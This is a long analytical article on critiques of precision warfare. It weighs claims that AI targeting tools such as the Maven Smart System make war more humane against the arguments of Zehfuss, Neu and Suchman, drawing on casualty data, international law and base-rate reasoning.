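# Critiques of Precision Warfare and the Claim That AI Targeting Makes War More Humane

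## What precision means, and the case that AI makes targeting more discriminate

Precision warfare is the use of sensors and guided weapons to hit chosen targets while doing little damage to anything else. Armed forces have long presented it as a way to fight with fewer civilian deaths. Over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence, mainly software that searches images and other data for targets, and several governments and researchers argue that this software can spare more civilians than guided bombs alone. Critics answer that "precision" describes the weapon and draws attention away from how people choose the target. Many of them work in critical security studies, which examines how people come to define threats, targets and legitimate violence. Maja Zehfuss, a scholar of international politics, raised the objection in a 2011 article on precision bombing, and Lucy Suchman,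 an anthropologist of technology, later applied it to AI.

### Accuracy, blast and the choice of target

Precision in war is the claim that force reaches the intended target and little else. A strike can fall short of it in three ways: the weapon can land in the wrong place, its blast can reach too far, or there may have been no good reason to aim at that spot. Accuracy, in the strict sense, concerns only where the weapon lands.

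Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. Suppose that misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow a bell curve, with standard deviation σ along each of two perpendicular axes. The share of weapons landing within a distance r is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting that share to one half gives a CEP of σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ, and substituting this back gives a formula in terms of the CEP alone:

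share within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

Half the weapons land within one CEP, about 94% within two and 99.8% within three. For a bomb with a CEP of five metres, those distances are five, ten and fifteen metres.

The same arithmetic explains why accuracy can spare bystanders. If a bomb must land within ten metres of a target to destroy it, a CEP of 100 metres gives each bomb a 0.7% chance, and a commander needs 100 bombs for an even chance of a hit. About fifty of them will land more than 100 metres from the target. With a CEP of ten metres, one bomb gives the same even chance. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, includes the well-known case of the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American crews flew hundreds of sorties against the bridge over seven years before a handful of newly developed laser-guided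 bombs destroyed it.

The formula holds only while the guidance works. A bomb that loses guidance does not follow the bell curve and may land almost anywhere. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, an unnamed Pentagon official warned that Chinese jamming and spoofing could cause weapons aimed at military targets to hit civilians.

Greater accuracy lets a force use a smaller warhead. The United States' examples include a missile, then in development, meant to deliver a ten-pound warhead within one metre of the target. But accuracy does not reduce the blast of a larger bomb. Houston Cantwell, a retired US Air Force general, told the magazine that he was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan one night in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in a town. He said that dropping five-hundred-pound bombs on the buildings would have been lawful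 but would have wrecked the neighbouring structures too. He and his wingman did not drop their bombs, and a gunship dealt with the firing positions fifteen minutes later.

Target identification means deciding, before firing, that a person, vehicle or building is a legitimate target. Improving CEP or warhead size cannot correct a mistaken identification. On August 29, 2021, a US drone struck a car in Kabul whose driver the military believed was a suicide bomber on his way to attack the airport. The driver was an aid worker, and the blast killed him and members of a family in the courtyard. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew the general lesson that a guided munition "has no value in mitigating civilian harm" when the attacker has mistaken civilians for a military target.

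### What the laws of war require

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, such as an arms depot or a radar. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Human Rights Watch (2016) called this a "delicate balancing", and there is no formula for it. Because the commander weighs only expected harm, the assessment leaves out a family nobody has noticed.

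An attack can therefore kill civilians without breaking the law, as the United States noted in its 2018 paper, so the lawfulness of strikes does not by itself show that they were humane. The law also requires parties to a conflict to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski argued that international debate about military AI had focused on whether machines would strike indiscriminately and had neglected this duty. They wanted states to ask how AI could help them meet it.

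### How AI-assisted targeting works

Most AI used in military targeting today is decision-support software, which gathers and analyses data and proposes targets or plans, while a person formally decides. The best-known example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could study. Project Maven used machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, to find and track vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. The data company Palantir later built the newer system, which handles many more kinds of data and many more of the tasks that lead up to a strike.

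Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, drew on remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to describe how US forces used Maven in the air campaign that began in February 2026. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from a British defence think tank, lists the same tasks in more detail. Together they give this sequence:

1. Sensors collect data: radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications.
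2. Detection software marks objects and people in the images, classifies them and follows them as they move.
3. The platform fuses these detections with other intelligence and with information about friendly forces on a single display.
4. The software proposes targets. Commanders can ask for a list by type, such as missile batteries, radar stations or senior officers, ranked by importance.
5. For a chosen target, it suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munition. Tools for estimating collateral damage, the military term for civilian death, injury or destruction that an attack causes without aiming at it, also belong here.
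6. A person reviews the proposal and approves or rejects it.
7. The unit strikes. The software then goes through the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

Nothing in this sequence changes a bomb's CEP. Maven's work lies before and after the weapon's flight, in identification, planning and assessment, so any gain in precision from it has to come through better knowledge of what is at the aim point and who is nearby. (Some munitions do carry software that recognises targets in flight, and there AI can affect where the weapon lands.)

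How well the person can review a target depends heavily on the time available and the kind of evidence. Inferring from phone records and social media that a man belongs to an armed group is a different task from finding a radar in an image. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case by critics of military AI, follows an analyst who has three minutes to check the evidence behind such an inference and skips part of it. The time pressure it depicts follows from the speed that militaries value in these systems.

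On March 9, 2026, US Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the platform is increasingly central to CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the change could "in theory" take Maven from proposing targets for human review to running the targeting itself. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From October 1, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every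 level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

### The case for AI precision

The argument for AI begins with the mistakes people make in combat. Larry Lewis, who spent years analysing civilian casualties for the US military, set it out in a report for the research organisation CNA (2018). Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. A sniper shot a farmer in a ditch, believing he was a combatant, and a helicopter crew fired on a convoy of women and children that it thought was about to attack. A human made the decision in each case, so a rule requiring a human to pull the trigger would not have protected these civilians.

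Lewis and Ilachinski wrote that between 2006 and 2008, US and allied commanders in Afghanistan also misunderstood why their forces were killing civilians. They assumed that the victims happened to be near a genuine target. Commanders took measures against that problem, but incidents kept rising because in about half of them the supposed target was itself civilian. In some of these cases, forces mistook civilians for fighters because of how they looked or behaved. In others, the military correctly identified a fighter and tracked his vehicle, but nobody noticed when a civilian vehicle took its place on the screen.

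Even when the target was genuine, the attackers had not anticipated most of the civilian harm that the two researchers reviewed. People were inside a building that looked empty, or had moved in after planners made their estimate. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing, so they can easily miss a passer-by at the edge of the scene.

Lewis and Ilachinski proposed four ways AI could address these failures. Software could watch the area around the target and warn when someone enters it. It could compare the images behind the original damage estimate with the latest ones and flag changes, such as extra cars beside a house. It could detect that the vehicle being tracked is no longer the one analysts first identified. And it could recognise a red cross or red crescent that an operator has overlooked, a function the Australian military had already tried in field experiments.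 They chose narrow pattern-recognition tasks because they thought AI was poorly suited to open-ended work, such as finding a different way to accomplish the mission.

They then asked whether such tools could have prevented the Kabul strike. A warning about people near the car might have led the crew to pause. The deeper error was about the driver. They noted that analysts routinely count a person's visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence against him, but have no matching procedure to look for evidence that he is a civilian. The driver had reportedly stopped that day at the office of the humanitarian organisation. Software that recorded civilian sites and routines could have counted that stop as evidence that he was a civilian. This reconstruction is plausible but untested, and it depends on someone having entered the office in the data and on the crew having time to heed the warning.

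The United States' 2018 paper makes a broader claim. It proposes that AI could search hours of surveillance video, as in Project Maven, and so make commanders more aware of civilians, hospitals and cultural sites. Better models could predict a weapon's effects and help planners choose a safer angle of attack. Robots sent ahead of a patrol could take the first fire, so that soldiers need not shoot back at once in self-defence. The paper also argues that militaries have an incentive to protect civilians, because indiscriminate force wastes ammunition and effort. The United States (2020) presented the same list of benefits to the UN talks again. Yet the 2018 paper's firmest evidence concerns the accuracy of guided munitions and the reduced blast of smaller warheads. On identification, where Lewis located half the problem in Afghanistan, it describes only what AI "could" do.

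Lewis himself gave a reason for caution about the argument from incentives. A study of one period of the war in Afghanistan found that drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of manned aircraft, although many people had expected their sharp cameras, long observation and small warheads to make them the most discriminate aircraft there. He blamed a complicated chain of command, poor sharing of information and confidence in the technology, which "lulled operational forces into adopting inadequate targeting procedures". The finding is limited to that war and period, but it shows that a better platform can come with worse results. By 2022 he and Ilachinski had also concluded that militaries were not acquiring equipment to protect civilians. Militaries had adopted guided bombs because they hit military targets more effectively.

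Some protective software has since moved beyond the proposal stage. Palantir sells a "collateral concern check" that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always uses the no-strike list, a register of protected sites that can be out of date, and users can add newer sources such as phone locations or aid workers' reports. A related Palantir application, which the US Air Force uses, has optional AI tools that flag possible civilians for an officer to confirm or reject. Air & Space Forces Magazine saw these functions in a company demonstration in June 2025. The demonstration showed that the tools exist, but it could not show how often officers switch them on, how wide a radius they set or how many civilians the tools have saved.

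When US commanders describe AI in operations, they mostly praise its speed. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports on a March 2026 video about the war in Iran, in which Admiral Brad Cooper credited his forces' progress to "lethality, precision and rapid innovation". He said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. In September Stanley credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Neither man claimed in these remarks that AI had reduced civilian deaths.

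Speed could help protect civilians if officers used the time saved to check targets again. Lewis and Ilachinski described a helicopter crew that saw two figures digging in a road, suspected a bomb, and moved to another vantage point because they did not have to shoot immediately. The figures were children. But officers could just as easily use the time saved to strike more targets. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he embraced the new tools for checking civilian risk but would not use them against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where he expected thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and few civilians near the most important ones. The unnamed Pentagon official took nearly the opposite view, saying that fighting at that speed would put civilians at much higher risk and that anything that made the disaster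 even a little smaller deserved consideration.

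## Zehfuss on precision bombing: how accurate weapons make war look ethical

Deptula and the Pentagon official disagreed about how careful an air force could be in a war over Taiwan, but both took the war as given. Zehfuss asks how the promise of careful bombing affects the decision to bomb. She answered this question in *Targeting: Precision and the production of ethics* (2011) and returned to it in *War and the Politics of Ethics* (2018), a book about wars that Western governments justify as protecting other people.

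### The argument

Governments say that guided weapons protect civilians. A few months into the war in Afghanistan, President George W. Bush said that US forces were striking "with fewer civilian casualties", and in 2014 President Barack Obama said that the United States carried out targeted killings only with "near certainty" of no civilian casualties. Michael Fallon, then Britain's defence secretary, went further and treated accuracy as a guarantee, claiming that the Brimstone missile "eliminates civilian casualties". Arms makers advertise in similar terms. Axel Heck, a political scientist who builds on Zehfuss, describes how Lockheed Martin's advertising for a bomb named SCALPEL likens its use to surgery.

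The protection of civilians then becomes proof that the war is ethical. Zehfuss argues that weapons also shape moral rules, though people usually assume that the rules come first and that armies look for weapons to satisfy them. She calls this influence the "production" of ethics. In a summary of her article, a commentator writing for Utrecht University explains that once a force can avoid killing bystanders, it comes under pressure to do so. Coalitions bring lawyers into targeting and appoint "red card holders", officers who can veto a strike if they expect too much collateral damage. A government can point to all this as evidence of its good conduct. According to a book review by Tripathi (2022), Zehfuss objects that ethics has by then shrunk to the question of whom to kill, and nobody questions the killing itself.

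Finally, the proof makes bombing easier to choose. Leaders who expect an almost bloodless campaign have less reason to avoid one, and commanders can attack places they once left alone. The Utrecht commentator credits the point about new targets to the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law* (2005). Unguided weapons had often made it too risky to bomb cities and "dual-use" facilities, such as power stations that serve both an army and the population. Schmitt thought that precision had both good and bad effects on the protection the law gives civilians. Zehfuss is much bleaker, concluding in the book's abstract that the commitment to ethics, "instead of constraining violence", enables and enhances it.

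Zehfuss calls it a paradox that a war meant to save people endangers them. In *Contemporary Western War and the Idea of Humanity* (2012), she added that talk of protecting humanity shuts these people out of politics. They appear as lives in need of rescue, and their situation seems to demand an urgent, violent solution.

Zehfuss studies how the word "precision" serves the people who use it. Tripathi notes that she does not examine whether precision bombing has made war less ethical. Her subject is a reasonable one for a book, but "enables and enhances" is a causal claim, which an analysis of language alone cannot establish.

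### Misses, later deaths and "accidents"

Zehfuss points out that the half of the weapons that fall outside the CEP circle also land somewhere. The Utrecht commentator paraphrases this as every miss being a hit on something else. This is correct, but it is equally true of every weapon, so the size of the circle matters more. Out of 10,000 bombs with a CEP of five metres, only about twenty would land more than fifteen metres from the aim point, plus any that lost their guidance. Those bombs can kill people who were nowhere near a target, but they are a small part of the danger.

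The blast is a larger part of the problem. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, whom the Utrecht commentator quotes, wrote that a Hellfire, the antitank missile that American drones carry, kills everyone within fifteen metres and wounds everyone within twenty. By those figures, a man ten metres from the aim point dies even if the missile lands exactly on it. Halving the CEP would not save him, but a smaller warhead or a decision not to fire might.

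Accuracy also doesn't help if the person hit was the wrong target. Zehfuss observed that drones often operate where the attacker has few people on the ground and relies on remote sensors and local partners, who may be mistaken or have their own reasons to mislead. This fits what Lewis found about misidentification in Afghanistan, and it is a much better reason to distrust the word "precision" than the fact that half of the bombs land outside the circle used to measure accuracy.

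Her point about what militaries count is stronger. She wrote that collateral damage assessments include "only immediate damage at the point of impact" (quoted in Michael Neu's 2019 review of the book). If bombs destroy a power station at night and kill nobody, the assessment records no civilian deaths, even if the waterworks' pumps lose electricity and people fall ill from untreated water over the following months. Zehfuss's 2011 article cites an estimate that as many as 100,000 people died indirectly after the 1991 Gulf War because air attacks had wrecked Iraq's water-purification and electricity plants. That estimate is high, and Iraq also faced trade sanctions and an uprising that year, so nobody can attribute every such death to the bombing. But even a tenth of the figure would be 10,000 people. Greater accuracy does not protect them, because the harm comes from hitting the intended target.

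Zehfuss's discussion of the word "accident" builds on the work of Patricia Owens, a scholar of international relations. Owens's *Accidents don't just happen* (2003) looked at events such as the bombing of Serb residential neighbourhoods and the destruction of Afghan refugee convoys, and argued that calling these deaths accidents made them seem permissible. Zehfuss added that if no Western military ever intends to kill civilians, then every civilian death it causes is an accident by definition, however powerful the bomb and however crowded the street. She concluded, "The killing of innocents is a structural possibility; it is not an aberration".

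In *Killing Civilians*, another article from 2012, Zehfuss turned to the rule against intentionally killing civilians. The rule restrains attackers, but it condemns only the deaths they intend, not those they merely foresee. A government can therefore expect to kill civilians, follow the rule, and cite its compliance as a reason to call the war just. According to Tripathi, she argues that the apparently obvious priority of saving non-combatants helps create the conditions in which they die.

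The argument about accidents succeeds when applied to a whole campaign. Suppose each strike has a 2% chance of killing a civilian. A pilot whose strike does so can sincerely call it an accident. But a government that orders a thousand of these strikes should expect about twenty to kill civilians, and the chance that none will is about two in a billion, so "accident" does not describe the campaign's civilian deaths.

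Fewer deaths are still a gain. If better weapons cut the risk to 0.5%, the same thousand strikes would include five deadly ones instead of twenty. The Utrecht commentator says explicitly that the critique is not a call for less precise bombing. Evangelista (2023) argues in *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* that more accurate bombing makes it easier to protect civilians, but that broad definitions of a military target keep putting them at risk. In the example, the gain disappears only if the government orders four thousand strikes instead of one thousand, or if it chooses targets whose destruction kills more people later.

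Zehfuss also worries that anyone who counts the dead and calls the number too high has accepted that a lower number would be fine. This seems to be her weakest point, because without such counts nobody could test her own claim, which Tripathi reports, that non-combatants have not become better protected as weapons have become more precise.

### From counting the dead to checking the procedure

Some historical evidence supports the idea that a way of bombing can change the standard by which people judge it. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *'The most humane of all weapons'*, studied American arguments about air power between the world wars. They coded 79 items from the *New York Times* and international law journals and found the moral arguments almost evenly divided. One side, which included Army and Navy officers who wanted to keep the air service subordinate, said bombing was wrong unless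 it spared civilians. The other side held that terrifying civilians was the humane course, because it would end wars quickly or deter them. Its best-known advocate was William "Billy" Mitchell, the senior American air commander in the First World War.

In the 1930s the airmen acquired a long-range bomber, the B-17, and the Norden bombsight, which the Navy had developed for its own purposes. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama drew up a doctrine of striking "vital centers" such as oil plants and transport hubs. With this doctrine, the airmen could claim a strategic role of their own without openly challenging the Army. They defended it by adopting their opponents' moral language, though their motives varied. Harold George, one of the instructors, told a federal commission in 1934 that military targets were better than civilian populations because hitting them produced better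 results, not because of "some precept of humanity". General Henry Arnold, later head of the wartime air force, called the bomber, when used with proper understanding, "the most humane of all weapons".

Goddard and Larkin argue that the moral test changed in the process from whether civilians died, which had concerned earlier critics, to whether the air force followed its doctrine of precise attack. In March 1945 American aircraft firebombed Tokyo and killed more than 100,000 people in one night. A bomber command report that month on the raids against Tokyo and three other cities said the object was to destroy industrial and strategic targets, not to bomb civilians indiscriminately.

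This is good evidence that officials can treat a procedure as a substitute for a result, but weaker evidence that the language of precision caused the deaths. British bombers also burned German cities, and the British justified it as retaliation, without a doctrine of precision. American officers resisted joining the British attacks on German morale, partly because they feared for their service's reputation. The doctrine therefore restrained them a little, though it also excused a great deal. Because the bombing of the 1940s was very inaccurate by later standards, the case shows what a claim to precision can excuse, but not what happens when bombs land within a few metres of their targets.

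### Does precision lead to more bombing?

Lawyers state the worry in terms of two bodies of rules, one for how to fight (*jus in bello*) and one for when to go to war (*jus ad bellum*). Anderson (2011), in *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum*, examined the claim that by improving conduct under the first, drones weaken a reason for restraint under the second. The idea predates drones. After NATO's air war over Kosovo, Michael Ignatieff asked in *Virtual war* (Prospect, 2000) what would restrain democracies from using force if war no longer demanded mobilisation or sacrifice from their citizens.

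The journalist Jeffrey Stern, who wrote a history of the laser-guided Paveway bomb, gives examples in the podcast Bateman and Stern (2026), *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars*. He describes Ronald Reagan's 1986 attack on Libya, which so few people planned that many in the White House did not know about it. Stern thinks the guided bomb made this possible, though he adds that the attack also needed new aircraft with a longer range. He is more sympathetic to the bombing of Serbia, which was limited in time and had a clear diplomatic aim. These cases make the claim plausible but do not settle it. Nobody can observe the wars that presidents would have declined if they had only had unguided bombs, and the United States bombed Korea and Vietnam on an enormous scale before it had many guided ones.

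Much of the firmer evidence that guided weapons open up new targets comes from Yemen. In *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, Bales and Mutschler (2025) studied the air campaign by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Their summary of the work, *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, uses figures from the Yemen Data Project, which records the strikes. The two states carried out more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. Over a third hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats, hospitals and waterworks, and the target of 39% could not be identified. Bales and Mutschler conclude that the coalition was trying to make life unliveable in Houthi-controlled areas. They argue that Saudi and Emirati commanders would have thought it a waste to carpet-bomb most of these places with unguided bombs, and that guided weapons made the attacks worthwhile.

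A precision-guided bomb can still kill civilians. On June 28, 2019, a US-made laser-guided bomb hit a home in Ta'iz governorate and killed six civilians, three of them children, according to Amnesty International's *U.S.-Made Bomb Used In Deadly Air Strike On Yemeni Civilians* (2019).

The war in Yemen supports Zehfuss's argument about the choice of targets, though the commanders' view of unguided bombing is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement. It fits the rest of her argument less well. She describes governments that bomb more because they believe they are sparing civilians, whereas Bales and Mutschler describe governments that used accurate weapons to harm civilians on purpose. They hold that political systems produce restraint, whatever the weapon. Autocrats control the press and face no free elections, so civilian deaths do them little political harm at home. The researchers'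 best evidence is that Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more closely to military targets when they flew against Islamic State in Syria, under American intelligence and targeting rules, than they did in Yemen. But the two wars differed in other ways too, including what the Gulf states wanted from them. The record of democracies also complicates their argument. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) attributes hundreds of civilian casualties to American operations in Yemen since December 2023, and Bales and Mutschler suggest that the weakening of checks on executive power may reduce restraint in the United States and Israel.

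### Neu's objections

Neu, a philosopher at the University of Brighton, shares Zehfuss's hostility to "ethical war" but thinks she concedes too much to it. He first objects that she reduces the violence of war to killing. She admits that killing is not the only problem with war but says it is what concerns many people most. Neu replies that war also maims, traumatises, displaces and starves people, and that drones subject whole populations to frightening surveillance. Later research supports him. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes a study of mobile-phone data from Yemen, which found that American drone strikes drove many civilians from their homes even when the strikes caused no civilian casualties. Bales and Mutschler give the example of a Russian cruise missile that destroys a substation in Mykolaiv, Ukraine, and leaves the apartment blocks around it standing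 but without heat, light or water. Zehfuss could accept all of this without giving up anything important, because it extends her point about wrecked waterworks to harms that death counts leave out.

Neu's other objection is harder for Zehfuss to accommodate. Following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, she describes Western governments as caught in an *aporia*, a situation with no right way forward. They may want to protect people from massacre, but they will kill people in doing so, and they cannot settle the decision by applying an ethical rule. Neu thinks she has accepted the dilemma as advocates of war present it, as a choice between bombing and not bombing. She does say that we should ask how the moment of decision arose and what else might be done, but he thinks she does not pursue those questions far enough. He argues that Western states were already involved before that moment through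 arms exports, land grabs and policies that kept countries poor, and that they could have changed any of these without attacking anyone.

Defenders of precision bombing compare a guided bomb with an unguided bomb on the same target, and the guided bomb is usually better. Zehfuss asks whether having the guided bomb made the attack more likely. Neu's comparison also includes what the government could have done years earlier, before anyone had proposed a target.

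## Suchman on AI: hitting a target and identifying one

Zehfuss wrote about the precision of bombs, and Suchman extended the argument to the software that helps people decide where to aim them in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020). She examined Project Maven in its early form, when it searched drone video, and the American drone campaigns that produced the video. She claims that officials who call such systems accurate confuse whether a weapon will hit its designated target with whether that target is legitimate. Improving the weapon does not remove the doubt about the target. Suchman applied this point to machine learning, but Chamayou had already made it about drones, as she acknowledges in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025).

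The "reinvention" in her title refers to *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a book by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. He drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, officers and defence officials to describe how American nuclear missiles, once accurate enough only to hit cities, became accurate enough to hit military sites. Nobody had fired these missiles at the Soviet Union, so engineers had to infer their wartime accuracy from test flights elsewhere. MacKenzie showed how much judgement went into that inference, and how military doctrine and relations between organisations helped make the results believable.

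His missiles had fixed targets. A missile silo does not move and nobody doubts what it is, so the open question was how close the warhead would land. In counterterrorism, the hard part is working out who the target is. Suchman argues that officials kept talking about accuracy as if the problem had not changed.

She takes a related distinction from critics of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A program can meet its specification even though the specification does not fit the world. One of these critics, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, illustrated the problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up echoes from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the warning held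 back, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. A mathematical proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the alarm, because such a proof compares a program with its designers' model of the world, and these designers had not included the moon in theirs.

Maven has the same problem. Software that draws a box around every pickup truck in a video has met its specification, but the boxes do not show whether the people in the trucks are fighters.

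### Movement as a sign of intent

Soldiers once recognised an enemy largely by his uniform. When fighters don't wear uniforms, American intelligence agencies have tried to recognise them by what they do. In 2013 Letitia Long, then director of the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial images, described a method called activity-based intelligence. She compared it to searching an ocean for an object that might or might not be a fish. She quoted Edwin Tse, a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman, who wrote that when friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". In his account, motion was the first sign of activity, and patterns of change gave the context for intent.

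Analysts call such a record of routine movements and contacts a "pattern of life". Suchman objects that analysts want to know what a person intends but settle for what he does, then for how he moves, and finally for changes between video frames, which software can measure. The frames don't show the purpose of the movement, so a van that stops at four houses before dawn may be collecting fighters or taking bakers to work.

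People also bring assumptions to the images. Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, retells legal scholar Christiane Wilke's account of a 2009 NATO airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a crowd gathered around the trucks. A German colonel, Georg Klein, watched the scene on grainy video from a bomber. When the bomber left to refuel, he could get more aircraft only by declaring an imminent threat to troops in contact with the enemy. He did so, though no troops were there. The pilots who arrived repeatedly questioned the order to attack, but the controller on the ground told them that, according to intelligence, everybody below was hostile. Their bombs killed more than 100 people, most of them arguably civilians.

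At Kunduz, a sharper camera might have helped a little, but the pilots already doubted what they were told, and their superiors overruled them. This is good evidence for Suchman's view that more data does not change a commander's mind once it is made up.

### The drone war in Pakistan

Suchman also uses casualty figures to dispute a claim by John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser. In a speech, *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (2012), Brennan said one could argue that no earlier weapon had made it easier to distinguish an al-Qaeda terrorist from innocent civilians. Suchman answers with a breakdown of the 3,341 people killed in strikes in Pakistan from 2004 through 2015:

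| Category | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-value targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other civilians | 534 | 16.0% |
| "Other" | 2,565 | 76.8% |

She attributes this analysis to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London. But the Bureau's *Graphic new visualisation for CIA’s drone war in Pakistan* (2013) explains that the categories come from a graphic by the design studio Pitch Interactive. The studio averaged the Bureau's casualty estimates and added a count of high-value targets from the New America Foundation.

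Ceasefire.ca's *Drone strikes in Pakistan visualized* explains that "other" covers people whom nobody could classify with the information available, so the breakdown does not show that three-quarters of the dead were civilians. Lawfare, a website on national security law, objected that the people in this group were almost surely overwhelmingly legitimate targets. The Bureau did not contend that they were civilians, press reports tended to call them militants, and the graphic had no category for an ordinary fighter. Lawfare added that the Bureau's estimates of civilian deaths were much higher than those of other organisations.

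Suchman's 2022 article gives good reason to distrust the press reports, which relied on usually unnamed officials. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. But a doubtful report that a man was a militant is not evidence that he was a civilian. By this count, fighters of every rank could make up between 1.6% and 78% of the dead. In a shorter version for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Suchman described the 52 high-value targets as the actual targets of the attacks, which is more than the figures show.

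Brennan was also comparing drones with other weapons, but the breakdown covers only drones. Lewis found that drones did worse than manned aircraft at sparing civilians during one period in Afghanistan, which challenges Brennan more directly. Neither set of figures measures the effect of Maven, because the Pakistan strikes and the period Lewis studied both came before it.

### What the software learns from

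People labelled 150,000 images by hand to train Maven's first software, using 38 classes of object. The Pentagon disclosed the number of classes but little about what they were. One press report mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck", and Suchman asks what would make a truck count as one. Software can learn the shape of a pickup, but unless the truck carries a flag or a mounted gun, the "ISIS" label has to be based on something else, such as the truck's location or what an analyst already believed about the driver.

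Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who then chaired a Pentagon advisory board, said in 2017 that machine learning was also much harder to apply to terrorism than to traffic, because it needs many examples and "terrorism is very rare".

Rarity causes trouble even for software that has learned well. Take an invented town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. A classifier flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. It therefore flags 90 fighters and 495 other people, 585 in all, and only 15% of the people on the list are fighters. In general, if fighters make up a share *p* of the population, and the classifier flags a share *s* of fighters and a share *f* of everyone else, then:

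share of flagged people who are fighters = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The developer could truthfully advertise this classifier as 95% correct, since it sorts 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly. But if commanders attacked everyone on the list, a missile that never missed would hit 495 people who were not fighters, though its accuracy would spare some of their neighbours. Cutting the false alarms by nine-tenths, through better software or a careful human check, would raise the share of fighters on the list to about 65%. If half the town were fighters, that share would be 95% with the original classifier.

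The example assumes that everybody agrees on who the hundred fighters are. Suchman does not accept this assumption, and her 2025 essay explains why a good test score would not satisfy her. Developers call their labelled data "ground truth" and score the software by how often its answers match the labels, so a high score shows that its answers match the labellers' judgements. If the labellers had counted every man who often telephoned a known fighter as a fighter, software with a perfect score would flag a brother or barber who often phoned him. The Obama administration's reported counting rule could similarly hide mistakes after a strike, because it would record any military-age men among the 495 as combatants unless someone later proved otherwise.

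Suchman sometimes questions whether categories such as "Islamic State militants" exist independently of the systems that classify people. She cannot apply this doubt to every category, because her own argument relies on the category of civilian. She cites civilian deaths against Brennan, and in 2025 she called the rule of distinction "crucial as a resource for legal accountability". Her argument is stronger in a more modest form, which is that a yes-or-no label hides legal disagreement about some people. Some people are plainly fighters and some are plainly civilians, but lawyers disagree about others, such as a man who sometimes drives for an armed group.

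### Can automation only make things worse?

Suchman concludes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that already rely on profiling and escape legal accountability. This conclusion is too strong. Her distinction between hitting a target and identifying one refutes the claim that a better missile solves the problem, but Maven's defenders claim that AI will improve identification itself.

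Robert Work, who launched Maven as deputy defence secretary, made this argument in 2021. He cited the CNA finding on misidentification in Afghanistan and pointed out that humans had made all of those errors. He called the idea that AI would do better a hypothesis "to be proven", but said there was a moral imperative to pursue it.

Suchman replies that Work treats human failure as a reason to automate, although the software has to learn from the same human practices. In 2020 she had called it "indefensible" to suppose that the situations of irregular war could be specified algorithmically. Machine learning developers would say that they supply examples instead of specifying what a fighter is. Her objection still applies to the examples, because somebody has to decide which people in them are fighters.

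Her reply shows that software cannot escape the assumptions in its training data, but not that it must make as many mistakes as people who share those assumptions. The soldiers' mistake was to see the Afghan girls' sickles as weapons, not to hold a disputed theory of who counts as an enemy. Software that could reliably tell a sickle from a rifle might have saved the girls, however its developers defined a fighter.

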